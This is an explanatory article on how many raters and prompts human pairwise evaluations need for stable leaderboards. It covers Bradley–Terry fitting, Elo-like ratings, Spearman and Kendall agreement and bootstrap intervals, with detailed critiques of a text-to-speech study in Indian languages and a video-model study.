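# How many raters and how many prompts human pairwise evaluation needs for a stable ranking

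## From pairwise judgments to a leaderboard

Human pairwise evaluation ranks systems that generate text, speech, images or video. A rater compares two systems' outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many of these votes into one score per system, and the sorted scores form a leaderboard. Collecting votes takes time and money, so anyone planning a study has to decide how many people to recruit and how many prompts to show them. Those numbers depend on the study's purpose, because the order of the systems can become stable while their scores are still imprecise, as Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) found for seven text-to-speech systems in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*.

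### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Speech researchers have long relied on the mean opinion score, the average of ratings that listeners give to one recording at a time, usually from 1 to 5. A listener's rating depends on what else the listener has heard. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this effect in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started with 187 systems that listeners had rated in one large test, then ran new tests on progressively smaller groups of the top-rated systems. Listeners spread their ratings across the scale to fit whichever systems they heard. In the smallest test, with 11 systems, the lowest-rated system scored 1.28 points below its original rating, although its recordings came from the same set as before. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech (2025)* accordingly advises researchers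 never to compare mean opinion scores across separate listening tests.

Asking raters which of two items is better removes the rating scale. The best-controlled evidence that this helps comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which could by itself have steadied the comparison-based rankings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. In a much smaller study of image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight raters likewise agreed more when comparing than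 when rating, and they worked faster.

Evidence from translation gives weaker support. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators either to mark the errors in one translation at a time or to pick the better of two. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was barely higher when translators picked the better translation. It rose from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. It rose further, to 0.251 and 0.359, when translators saw two translations together and still marked every error. Song and colleagues estimate that only picking the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors.

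There is also a practical reason to use pairwise comparisons on a public website. Chatbot Arena lets visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) chose comparisons because they saw no way to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading rubric.

Pairwise comparisons don't measure absolute quality. If every speech system in a study produces unclear speech, one of them still ranks first. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by using the paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed closely as fixed points, then using comparisons to determine the order around them.

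### Raters, prompts and judgments

A pairwise study has three sizes, and it is easy to take one for another. Raters are the people who compare. Prompts are the test inputs given to the systems: sentences to read aloud, questions to answer, scenes to film. Judgments are single verdicts, each by one rater on one pair of outputs for one prompt. Two products tie them together, if "per rater" and "per prompt" stand for averages:

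judgments = raters × judgments per rater

judgments = prompts × judgments per prompt

*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) collected 2,696 judgments of video models from seven raters on 50 prompts, or about 385 per rater and 54 per prompt. The six models form 15 pairs, so the 50 prompts yield 750 pairs of clips, and each pair of clips received fewer than four judgments on average.

Chatbot Arena, by contrast, spreads its votes across many raters and prompts. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Most prompts get a single vote because users write their own.

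The total number of judgments is therefore a poor measure of how widely a study sampled raters or prompts. A total of 3,000 judgments can come from 10 raters who make 300 each, or from 300 raters who make 10 each. If one of the 10 raters has an unusual dislike of a certain voice, that dislike can affect up to 300 judgments.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Systems can be ranked by win rate, the share of its comparisons that each system won. This works when every system meets every other equally often, but fails when some have faced easier opponents. Large studies are seldom perfectly balanced, because new systems are added late and some systems cover only a few languages.

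The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model. According to Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each system i a positive strength πᵢ and sets the probability that a rater prefers i to j at

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A system with twice the strength of its opponent should win two comparisons out of three. The same model has a second form, which uses the score sᵢ = ln πᵢ:

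P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so analysts have to fix the zero point by convention. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so a system's strength is the odds that it beats an average system.

The strengths come from the votes by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of strengths, the model assigns a probability to each vote that raters actually cast. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole data set, and the fit is the set of strengths that makes it as large as possible. In practice one maximizes the logarithm,

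log-likelihood = Σ wᵢⱼ × ln( πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) )

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. At the maximum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each system equals the number it really had, given the opponents it met.

A solution does not always exist. If one system has won every comparison, raising its estimated strength always improves the fit to the votes, so the estimate grows without limit. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) state in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that a solution exists exactly when, for every division of the systems into two groups, each group contains a system that has beaten a member of the other. Small studies with one very weak system can fail to meet this condition. Newman's remedy is to give each system one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent.

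Leaderboards rarely print sᵢ itself. Most convert it to a scale that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Inbasekar and colleagues use

rating = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀ πᵢ

with the geometric mean of the strengths at 1. The 1500 is an arbitrary centre. The 400 means that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of being preferred. Smaller gaps are closer to a coin toss than they may look on a leaderboard: 100 points correspond to 64%, 50 points to 57%, and 10 points to 51.4%.

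### A worked example

In this invented example, raters have made 170 judgments on three systems, A, B and C. Each row shows how often that system beat the one in each column.

| | beat A | beat B | beat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 36 | 8 |
| **B** | 24 | – | 80 |
| **C** | 2 | 20 | – |

B has the highest win rate, 65% (104 of 160), compared with 63% (44 of 70) for A. But most of B's comparisons were against the weak C, while most of A's were against B, which it beat 36 times to 24.

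Newman's fitting procedure starts with every strength at 1 and then updates the systems in turn:

new πᵢ = [ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) ] / [ Σⱼ wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) ]

In the numerator, a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. A's first update is its wins divided by its losses, 44/26 = 1.69. The first pass ends with A at 1.69, B at 2.36 and C at 0.57, which puts B in front. B's 80 wins over C counted as wins over an equal, because C's strength was still 1 when B was updated. The second pass uses C's lower strength, and the values become 3.37, 2.27 and 0.59, which puts A ahead of B. Further passes hardly change the ratios between the values, and rescaling the values to a geometric mean of 1 gives the final result.

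| System | Win rate | Strength π | Score s | Elo-like rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 2.01 | 0.70 | 1622 | 1 |
| B | 65% | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1557 | 2 |
| C | 20% | 0.36 | −1.03 | 1321 | 3 |

The fitted model predicts that A beats C 85% of the time, while the raw votes show 80%. Because there are only 10 direct comparisons between A and C, the prediction relies heavily on indirect evidence that A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Using indirect evidence lets a leaderboard rank systems that raters have rarely or never compared directly. The model also assumes that one score per system is enough. If raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce their votes, and the fitted scores would only be the nearest approximation.

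### Ties and the order of votes

Raters often cannot choose between two outputs, so the ranking method has to handle ties. The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, adding 0.5 to both wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ. Roger Davidson proposed a more careful alternative in 1970. It gives ties their own probability, which is highest for evenly matched systems, and fits one extra parameter for how common ties are overall. Both treatments ignore the difference between two good outputs and two bad ones, even when voters have a separate "both are bad" button, as on Chatbot Arena.

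An Elo-like scale does not imply an Elo calculation. In chess, a player's rating changes after every game. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the rule as

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and K sets the size of the steps. The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Let two systems start at 1500 with K = 32, and let each win one vote. If A wins first, A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. B's win then counts as a mild upset and moves the ratings by more than 16 points, so A finishes at 1498.5 and B at 1501.5. Reverse the two votes and A finishes ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit calls the two systems equal in both cases.

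Weighting recent games more heavily makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but a fixed version of a chatbot does not improve between votes. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes between two models and found that, when the true win rate was near one half, ratings from a single sequence were unstable and could rank the weaker model higher. Averaging over at least 100 random reorderings stabilized the ratings. Chatbot Arena began with sequential Elo and switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the blog post that announced the change, notes that the site had the full history of votes and that most of its models stayed the same over time. The leaderboard still uses a Bradley–Terry fit, computed with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking package.

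### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Checking whether a smaller study would have given the same leaderboard requires a number that measures how closely two rankings agree. For example, a full study might rank five systems in the order V, W, X, Y, Z, while a smaller one puts V third.

| System | Rank in full study | Rank in small study | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
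| W | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho works from the differences in rank. For n systems without tied ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here Σd² is 6 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. ρ is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones.

Kendall's tau works from pairs of systems. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of all pairs:

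τ = (same − opposite) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

Five systems form 10 pairs. The two studies disagree on V against W and on V against X, and agree on the other eight, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.

Rho penalizes one long fall more than several short ones. If the small study had instead swapped V with W and Y with Z, two pairs would still be in the wrong order and tau would still be 0.60, but rho would be 0.80. Tau also tends to be lower than rho on the same data. When Cooper and Yamagishi compared their original listening test with the new ones for the same top 11 systems, rho was 0.83 and tau 0.66 for the broadest new test, and rho was 0.31 and tau 0.24 for the narrowest. A target such as 0.95 is therefore stricter for tau than for rho. Both measures depend only on rank order, so swapping two neighbours with nearly equal scores lowers them exactly as much as swapping two neighbours with very different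 scores.

### The bootstrap

Rank correlation describes the order. For the scores, most studies report an interval around each one, usually computed with the bootstrap, which treats the collected data as a stand-in for the population they came from.

1. Resample: draw at random from the data, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one. Some votes appear twice or more and others drop out.
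2. Refit the Bradley–Terry model to the new set.
3. Repeat both steps many times. Anand and colleagues did so 500 times, Inbasekar and colleagues 1,000 times.
4. Take percentiles: for each system, sort the scores from all the refits and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of a 95% interval.

Inbasekar and colleagues drew whole prompts, each with all its votes, rather than single votes. This choice affects the width of the intervals.

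In the worked example, A leads B by 65 points after 170 judgments. If the votes are independent, a standard large-sample approximation to the bootstrap gives a 95% interval of about 65 ± 86 points for that lead, and B would lead in roughly 7% of the refits. A probably ranks above B, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

A leaderboard's ranks can reflect this uncertainty. Chiang and colleagues give each system a rank of one plus the number of systems whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so systems with overlapping intervals can share a rank. The chatbot site, now called Arena, shows a raw rank and a rank spread beside each score. The raw rank depends only on the score, while the spread runs from the best to the worst rank the intervals allow.

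## A speech study that varied raters and sentences

### Listener numbers before 2026

Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, surveyed the papers from Interspeech 2014, a large annual conference on speech research, and found 64 that had tested synthetic speech on human listeners. Of the 24 studies that ran preference tests, a group that includes pairwise comparisons, 15 had 20 or fewer listeners, and 10 of those had ten or fewer. Of the 22 studies that used mean opinion scores, 13 had 20 or fewer. Every study with more than 50 listeners recruited them through a crowdsourcing site.

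Wester and colleagues reanalysed the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a regular competition between speech systems, to find out how many listeners would have been enough. In the challenge, 50 paid listeners in soundproof booths, 92 online volunteers and 52 speech experts had rated eleven systems, one of which was natural human speech. Wester and colleagues drew progressively larger groups of these listeners, 1,000 times at each size, and used Kendall's tau to compare each group's ranking of the systems with the ranking from all listeners. A decade later, Anand and colleagues used much the same method with Spearman's rho instead.

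With 30 paid listeners, tau for naturalness was above 0.98. Most of the remaining disagreement came from two pairs of systems that often swapped places. The volunteers' naturalness rankings matched the full ranking less closely, perhaps because some volunteers had poor listening equipment. Wester and colleagues recommended at least 30 listeners and at least 150 judgments per mean opinion score, and considerably more of both for crowdsourced tests. The two minimums describe the same sample, since each Blizzard listener rated each synthetic system five times for naturalness (30 × 5 = 150).

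The Blizzard listeners had also rated how similar each voice was to the original speaker's, and those rankings never fully stabilized. Each listener had given only one similarity rating per system, and much of the instability came from this shortage of ratings rather than a shortage of listeners. When Wester and colleagues plotted the number of detectable differences between systems against the number of ratings instead of the number of listeners, most of the gap between naturalness and similarity disappeared.

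Researchers should be careful about applying the 2015 minimums today. The Blizzard systems varied widely, and Wester and colleagues warned that small differences could take much more data to detect. Many current systems produce speech that is hard to tell from a human's. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that mean opinion scores have saturated as a result, which hides the differences between the best systems.

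The minimums also come from ratings of single recordings, and comparisons may depend less on the number of listeners. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated 113 of Google's crowdsourced listening tests, each with about 1,000 recordings or pairs of recordings. The original and repeated results correlated at 0.975 for direct comparisons and at 0.835 for differences between two systems' mean opinion scores. Mean opinion scores changed more on repetition when tests had fewer listeners, but Camp and colleagues found no such significant relationship for comparisons.

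Listening tests now vary widely in size. For *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), 25 listeners each rated 784 samples, for a total of 19,600 ratings. That is fewer listeners than Wester and colleagues recommended, but nearly 800 judgments per system, about five times their minimum. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) collected approximately 392,000 ratings of speech clips, with three people rating each clip.

Reporting has improved less. In *Enabling the replicability of speech synthesis perceptual evaluations*, Le Maguer, Lecorvé and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers still often omit basic details such as the exact question they asked listeners. The reviewers' guide *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* now requires every paper to report the number of listeners, samples per system and ratings per sample. It sets no minimum for any of them, and refers reviewers to Wester and colleagues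 for judging whether a study has enough listeners.

### The design of the 2026 study

Anand and colleagues tested seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Six of the systems are commercial products, and the seventh, Indic F5, is open source.

The systems read from a set of 5,357 sentences, about 536 per language. The researchers took most of them from public sources covering 16 domains, such as news and conversation. They also used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write difficult sentences, including tongue twisters and dense scientific text. Language experts accepted, corrected or discarded each sentence. English words, which are common in everyday Indian speech, appear in 4,164 of the sentences, and 1,752 contain numerals, formulas or other symbols.

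The 1,915 raters were native speakers from 22 Indian states, and all but 114 were 40 or younger. They had to pass two tests before taking part, unlike visitors to a public voting site. In the first, they had to tell a clean recording from an obviously degraded one, and in the second, they judged further recordings and justified their choices. Those who passed received training on the guidelines and the software.

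For each comparison, a rater saw a sentence, listened to two anonymous recordings of it, and answered that the first was better, the second was better, both were good, or both were bad. The software locked this answer before asking the rater to compare the recordings on six specific qualities, such as intelligibility and expressiveness, so the detailed questions could not influence the overall preference. Where a system offered several voices, the researchers compared only voices of the same gender.

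The overall preferences went into a Bradley–Terry fit with 500 bootstrap refits. As on Chatbot Arena, systems with overlapping intervals could share a rank.

### The full leaderboard

| Rank | System | Score and 95% interval | Win rate | Comparisons | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 1128.53 ± 3 | 70% | 46,023 | 10 |
| 2 | Eleven Labs v3 | 1056.28 ± 2 | 57% | 40,800 | 9 |
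| 2 | Sonic 3 | 1050.83 ± 3 | 56% | 33,795 | 8 |
| 4 | Bulbul v3 Beta | 1021.91 ± 3 | 52% | 42,221 | 9 |
| 5 | Speech 2.8 HD | 993.94 ± 6 | 47% | 7,834 | 2 |
| 6 | GPT-4o-mini TTS | 942.76 ± 4 | 40% | 15,207 | 5 |
| 7 | Indic F5 | 805.75 ± 3 | 19% | 42,130 | 10 |

Anand and colleagues describe the scale only as Elo-like, but the win rates fit the usual 400-point convention. Under that convention, Gemini's 72-point lead over Eleven Labs means raters would prefer Gemini about 60% of the time. Eleven Labs leads Sonic by only 5 points, so raters would prefer it about 51% of the time.

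Anand and colleagues treat Eleven Labs and Sonic as tied for second place. The printed intervals are 0.45 points apart, with the lower end for Eleven Labs at 1054.28 and the upper end for Sonic at 1053.83. The margins are given as whole numbers, though, so the unrounded intervals presumably overlap. The other five neighbouring pairs on the full leaderboard are each at least 28 points apart, so their order is fairly clear.

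The leaderboard pools ten languages, and most of the systems don't support all of them. Raters evaluated Speech 2.8 HD in only two, so they never compared all seven systems in the other eight. It also has the fewest comparisons and the widest interval. The order of the middle systems varied by language and domain, which the pooled ranking doesn't show.

### The two reliability curves

Anand and colleagues tested how much of their data they had needed by recomputing the leaderboard from smaller samples. For each sample, they measured Spearman's rho between its ranking and the full-evaluation leaderboard, with a target of 0.95, and the average end-to-end width of the bootstrap intervals. They first increased the number of raters, then increased the number of sentences with the number of raters fixed at 200. They also repeated the analysis with fewer systems.

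| Systems | Raters needed for rho ≥ 0.95 | Mean interval width at that point | Sentences needed with 200 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | – | about 500 |
| 5 | about 200 | 17.36 | about 1,000 |
| 7 | about 100 | 21.47 | about 1,000 |

Anand and colleagues give a general range of 100 to 200 raters, with no separate figure for three systems. Ranking seven systems took fewer raters to reach the target than ranking five, partly because swapping two adjacent systems lowers rho less in a longer list.

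The scores were still quite imprecise when the order met the target. The score intervals in the full leaderboard are about 7 points wide on average. With 100 raters and seven systems, they were three times as wide, which is four times the 5-point gap between Eleven Labs and Sonic. Anand and colleagues conclude that the order becomes stable before the scores become precise. They advise readers to trust the overall order at this scale but to be cautious about small differences between neighbouring systems.

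The curve for the number of sentences has a similar shape. Beyond 1,000 sentences, or 500 for three systems, adding more mainly narrowed the intervals and had little effect on the ranking.

These thresholds apply to a leaderboard that pools ten languages. The researchers balanced their sentence samples across languages, so 1,000 sentences means roughly 100 per language. If the raters were spread evenly too, which the researchers don't specify, 100 raters would mean only about 10 per language. Someone ranking systems in Tamil alone can't take either 100 or 10 as the number of raters required, because the pooled ranking averages out some of the peculiarities of each language and a Tamil ranking would not.

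### The missing judgment counts

Anand and colleagues don't report how many judgments went into each point on their curves. This is a serious gap for anyone planning a study, because a larger group of raters normally supplies more judgments as well. If each rater makes 60 comparisons, going from 100 raters to 200 also raises the total from 6,000 to 12,000. Any improvement in rho could come from the wider range of people or from the additional judgments. Wester and colleagues had the same problem with their similarity ratings, but could resolve it because they plotted their results against the number of ratings as well as the number of listeners.

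A test of raters alone would hold the total number of judgments fixed, for example by comparing 100 raters who make 60 judgments each with 200 raters who make 30 each. Neither curve does this, so neither shows how to divide a fixed number of judgments.

The missing counts are also hard to reconstruct. Anand and colleagues say each rater evaluated 150 randomly chosen sentences, so 1,915 raters should have produced about 287,000 comparisons. They report just over 120,000, or about 63 per rater. The leaderboard's comparison column adds up to 228,010, but this counts each comparison twice, once for each system, so the actual total is 114,005, or about 60 per rater. Many raters may have stopped early, or the researchers may have discarded some of the data. They don't explain either discrepancy.

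The interval widths give a rough idea of how many judgments went into the rater curve, because such intervals shrink approximately with the square root of the number of judgments. A hundred average raters, with about 6,000 judgments between them, should have produced intervals about 30 points wide. The reported average width of 21.47 would take nearly twice as many judgments. Perhaps the researchers drew mostly on raters who had completed more of their 150 sentences. Whatever the reason, multiplying the number of raters by 60 is not a reliable way to estimate the missing totals.

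The number of judgments probably changed along the sentence curve too. Two hundred average raters would have made about 12,000 judgments, or a little over two for each of the 5,357 sentences. If the researchers kept only the judgments on 1,000 sentences, about 2,200 would remain, less than a fifth of the total. They could have trimmed the larger samples to keep the number of judgments constant, but they don't mention doing so.

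If they did sample this way, the two curves seem inconsistent. For five systems, 200 raters reached the target with only about a fifth of their judgments, those on 1,000 sentences. Yet on the rater curve, where the researchers presumably used every sentence, 100 raters fell short even though they would have had more than twice as many judgments. Having many different raters may matter a great deal, even when each contributes little, or the researchers may have sampled the data differently for the two curves. We can't tell which without the counts.

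The choice of systems in the smaller sets also matters, but Anand and colleagues don't name them. Gemini, Bulbul and Indic F5 are more than 100 points apart, so a small study should rank them correctly. Gemini, Eleven Labs and Sonic would be much harder to rank because the last two are nearly equal. Only 5 of the 35 ways to choose three of the seven systems include both Eleven Labs and Sonic, compared with 10 of the 21 ways to choose five. The researchers may have averaged over many sets or picked a single one. The difference between 500 sentences for three systems and 1,000 for five could therefore reflect the difficulty of the sets as well as their size.

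The researchers have released their data as *SpeechArenaBench*, under the name of AI4Bharat, one of the organizations that ran the study. The public description gives the same figure of 150 sentences per rater, but does not list the judgments behind each point or name the smaller sets of systems. Each record contains the sentence, the language, the two systems, the overall preference and an anonymous code for the rater, so anyone who accepts the access conditions can count each rater's comparisons. They can also redraw the rater curve with the number of judgments held constant, and repeat this for every possible set of three or five systems.

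## What agreement with the full leaderboard measures

Anand and colleagues judged each smaller sample by how closely its ranking matched the ranking from all their data, as Wester and colleagues had in 2015. This test makes sense because nobody knows the true order of the systems, and the ranking from all the data is the best estimate available. But the resulting correlation depends on how many systems are ranked and how much of the full data the sample contains, as well as on the quality of the sample.

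### What a correlation of 0.95 allows

When two neighbours swap places, each moves by one rank, so Σd² is 2. For n systems, Spearman's formula then gives

ρ = 1 − 12 / ( n(n² − 1) )

The cost of a swap falls quickly as the list grows.

| Systems | Rho after one swap | Share of draws that must be in perfect order for a mean rho of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.900 | 50% |
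| 6 | 0.943 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 0.964 | none |
| 11 | 0.991 | none |

The last column assumes that every imperfect ranking contains exactly one swap. With three systems, a swap lowers agreement by 0.5, so at most one draw in ten can contain a swap if the samples are to meet the target. With seven, the samples would still meet the target if every draw contained a swap, or even if the draws averaged 1.4 separate swaps each.

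This could be why Anand and colleagues' seven systems reached the target with about 100 raters while five systems needed about 200. Suppose the five included the nearly tied Eleven Labs and Sonic, and that small samples ordered those two correctly only half the time. Even with every other system ranked correctly, mean rho would be 0.95, and any further mistake would push it below the target. With seven systems, the same error rate lowers mean rho only to 0.982, which leaves room for almost one more swap per draw.

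The results for sentences don't fit this explanation as well. The threshold is strictest for three systems, yet ranking three took only half as many sentences as ranking five or seven. But most sets of three leave out Eleven Labs or Sonic, and if the researchers averaged over all possible sets, mean rho would still be 0.964 even if the order of those two were always random. So the arithmetic may explain the difference in raters, but it can't be the only influence on the curves.

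Kendall's tau has the same problem. One swap among seven systems lowers tau to 0.905, so a mean of 0.95 requires perfect order in nearly half the draws. Wester and colleagues' tau of 0.98, for eleven systems, means that an average of about 0.5 pairs out of 55 were in the wrong order. That is a much stricter result than a rho of 0.95 for seven systems, even though the two values look similar.

### A sample inside its own reference

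A sample drawn from the full data will agree with the full leaderboard partly because the leaderboard's data include the sample. This effect is easiest to calculate for a simple average.

Suppose a study has N independent judgments, each with variance σ² around the true value. A random subsample of m judgments has the average x̄ₘ, and the other N − m judgments have the average x̄ᵣ. The average of the full sample is a weighted mix of the two:

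x̄_N = (m/N) x̄ₘ + (1 − m/N) x̄ᵣ

The difference between the subsample and the full sample is therefore

x̄ₘ − x̄_N = (1 − m/N)(x̄ₘ − x̄ᵣ)

The two averages on the right share no judgments, so the variance of their difference is σ²/m + σ²/(N − m). Multiplying this by (1 − m/N)² and simplifying gives the first row below.

| The subsample's average compared with | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|
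| The full sample | σ² (1/m − 1/N) |
| The true value | σ² (1/m) |
| An independent study of size N | σ² (1/m + 1/N) |

When the subsample is half of the full sample, the first variance is half the second and a third of the third. When m equals N, the subsample is the full sample, so the first variance is zero but the other two are not. Agreement at full size is therefore perfect, however noisy the data are. Bradley–Terry scores aren't simple averages, but with enough data their differences behave in much the same way.

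The overlap hardly matters when the subsample is small. Anand and colleagues' thresholds of 100 and 200 raters are about 5% and 10% of their 1,915 raters, so comparing with the full leaderboard understates the variance against the truth by only about those percentages. The overlap may matter more for Wester and colleagues' recommendation of 30 listeners, because they had only 50 paid listeners and 30 would be 60% of any reference built from that group alone.

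An experiment on language model benchmarks supports this reasoning. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether a few questions from a large benchmark can rank models as the whole benchmark does. They split each benchmark into halves, chose a small set of questions from one half, and compared the set's ranking of the models with the ranking from each half. For whole benchmarks, the agreement was almost the same with either half. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, a set of 100 is less than 2% of the half it came from, so the overlap could inflate agreement only slightly.

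Researchers who evaluate search engines have run into this problem with larger subsets. They rank search systems by average performance on a set of topics, which are the equivalent of prompts. In earlier experiments, an average subset of 22 topics reached a tau of 0.8 against a full set of 50. In *Fewer Topics?*, Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues objected that such correlations must approach 1 as the subset becomes a large part of the full set, so the result might not hold with a larger full set.

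When Roitero and colleagues repeated the analysis with sets of 149, 249 and 1,153 topics, average agreement seemed, if anything, higher. That is reassuring, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because the collections also contained different systems, with 26 in the largest and 96 in the original. They also searched for the worst possible subsets. In the largest collection, they found a subset of about 500 topics, nearly half of the total, whose ranking had a tau of zero with the full ranking. A random draw is very unlikely to produce such a subset, but a large sample chosen in some other way could still rank the systems very differently from the full set.

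Psychologists have the same difficulty with shortened intelligence tests. A short form consists of a few subtests from the full test, so any measurement error in those subtests enters both scores and inflates the correlation between them. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* uses the Levy formula to correct for this shared error. Leaderboard studies could make a similar correction, or at least report what share of the reference each subsample makes up.

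### Six video models and 50 prompts

In the *WORLDJEN* study of video models, Inbasekar and colleagues overlooked the overlap. They ranked six models on 50 prompts, first with human votes and then with an AI judge.

The seven human raters watched two anonymous clips side by side and had to choose one. Three of them, including a co-author of the study, judged all 750 pairs of clips and supplied 2,250 of the 2,696 votes. On average, two raters agreed on 66.9% of the pairs they both judged, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The co-author judged all 750 pairs a second time and made the same choice in 89.7% of them.

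The AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored each clip from 1 to 5 on ten questions for each of up to 16 aspects of quality. For each prompt, the model with the higher average score won the comparison. Both sets of results then went into a Bradley–Terry fit.

| Model | Human rating and 95% interval | AI judge's rating and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1614 (1595–1635) | 1652 (1590–1728) |
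| Kling v2.6 Pro | 1572 (1552–1592) | 1628 (1571–1697) |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 1518 (1500–1538) | 1509 (1454–1569) |
| LTX-2 | 1479 (1460–1500) | 1504 (1444–1560) |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 1462 (1443–1482) | 1433 (1374–1485) |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1355 (1333–1376) | 1274 (1212–1323) |

The intervals are not directly comparable. Inbasekar and colleagues resampled whole prompts for the AI judge, but single votes for the human ratings.

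They divide the models into three tiers, with Veo and Kling at the top, the next three in the middle and Wan 2.1 at the bottom. They consider the order within each tier uncertain because the intervals overlap. The intervals from the AI judge's ratings do overlap, but those from the human ratings separate some models within a tier. Veo's interval lies just above Kling's, and Wan v2.2's lies above Hunyuan's. Only LTX-2's interval meets those of its neighbours in the middle tier.

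The AI judge put all six models in the same order as the human raters, for a rho of 1. Inbasekar and colleagues cautiously treat this as agreement about the tiers. Getting the tiers right does not guarantee a rho of 1, though they say it does. Twelve orders respect the three tiers, and their correlations with the human ranking range from 0.714 to 1. A judge that sorted the models into the right tiers but ordered them randomly within each tier would average 0.857 and match the whole ranking one time in twelve. Those two numbers are a useful baseline for the study's test of how many prompts it needed.

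### The test of how many prompts are enough

For that test, Inbasekar and colleagues drew 500 random subsets of the 50 prompts at each of several sizes. They refitted the ratings for each subset and compared the resulting ranking with the one from all 50 prompts. They used the AI judge's scores throughout, so the results are only indirect evidence about human studies.

| Prompts in subset | Share of the reference | Mean rho | Middle 95% of rho values | Draws in perfect order |
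|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.875 | 0.657–1 | 13.2% |
| 20 | 40% | 0.944 | 0.829–1 | 33.2% |
| 30 | 60% | 0.959 | 0.886–1 | 39.0% |
| 40 | 80% | 0.972 | 0.886–1 | 54.4% |
| 50 | 100% | 1.000 | 1–1 | 100% |

With ten prompts, the rankings were barely better than guessing the order within the correct tiers. The average error among imperfect rankings at that size was equivalent to two and a half swaps of neighbours. With 40 prompts, almost half the draws still had errors, nearly all of them single swaps, even though each subset contained four-fifths of the reference prompts. Mean rho passed 0.95 between 20 and 30 prompts, where fewer than 40% of the draws had the right order.

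The last row tells us nothing about stability, because there is only one way to choose 50 prompts out of 50. All 500 draws were the same set, so they had to give the same ranking. Inbasekar and colleagues cite the 100% as a reason to trust the full order despite the overlapping intervals, and describe the draws as "500 independent bootstrap subsamples". But a bootstrap draws with replacement, so a typical sample of 50 would contain only about 32 different prompts, and the ranking could change.

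Inbasekar and colleagues also varied how many questions the AI judge answered about each aspect of a clip, and measured how much the models' scores changed from draw to draw. The variance fell steadily and reached zero at ten questions, because ten was the full set and every draw was then the same. Zero variance here does not mean that the scores were free of error.

When Inbasekar and colleagues had the AI judge score the same clips a second time with the same questions, the order changed slightly. Wan v2.2 and LTX-2 changed places in the ranking by average score, and LTX-2 and Hunyuan changed places in the ranking by Bradley–Terry rating. For both rankings, rho between the two runs was 0.943.

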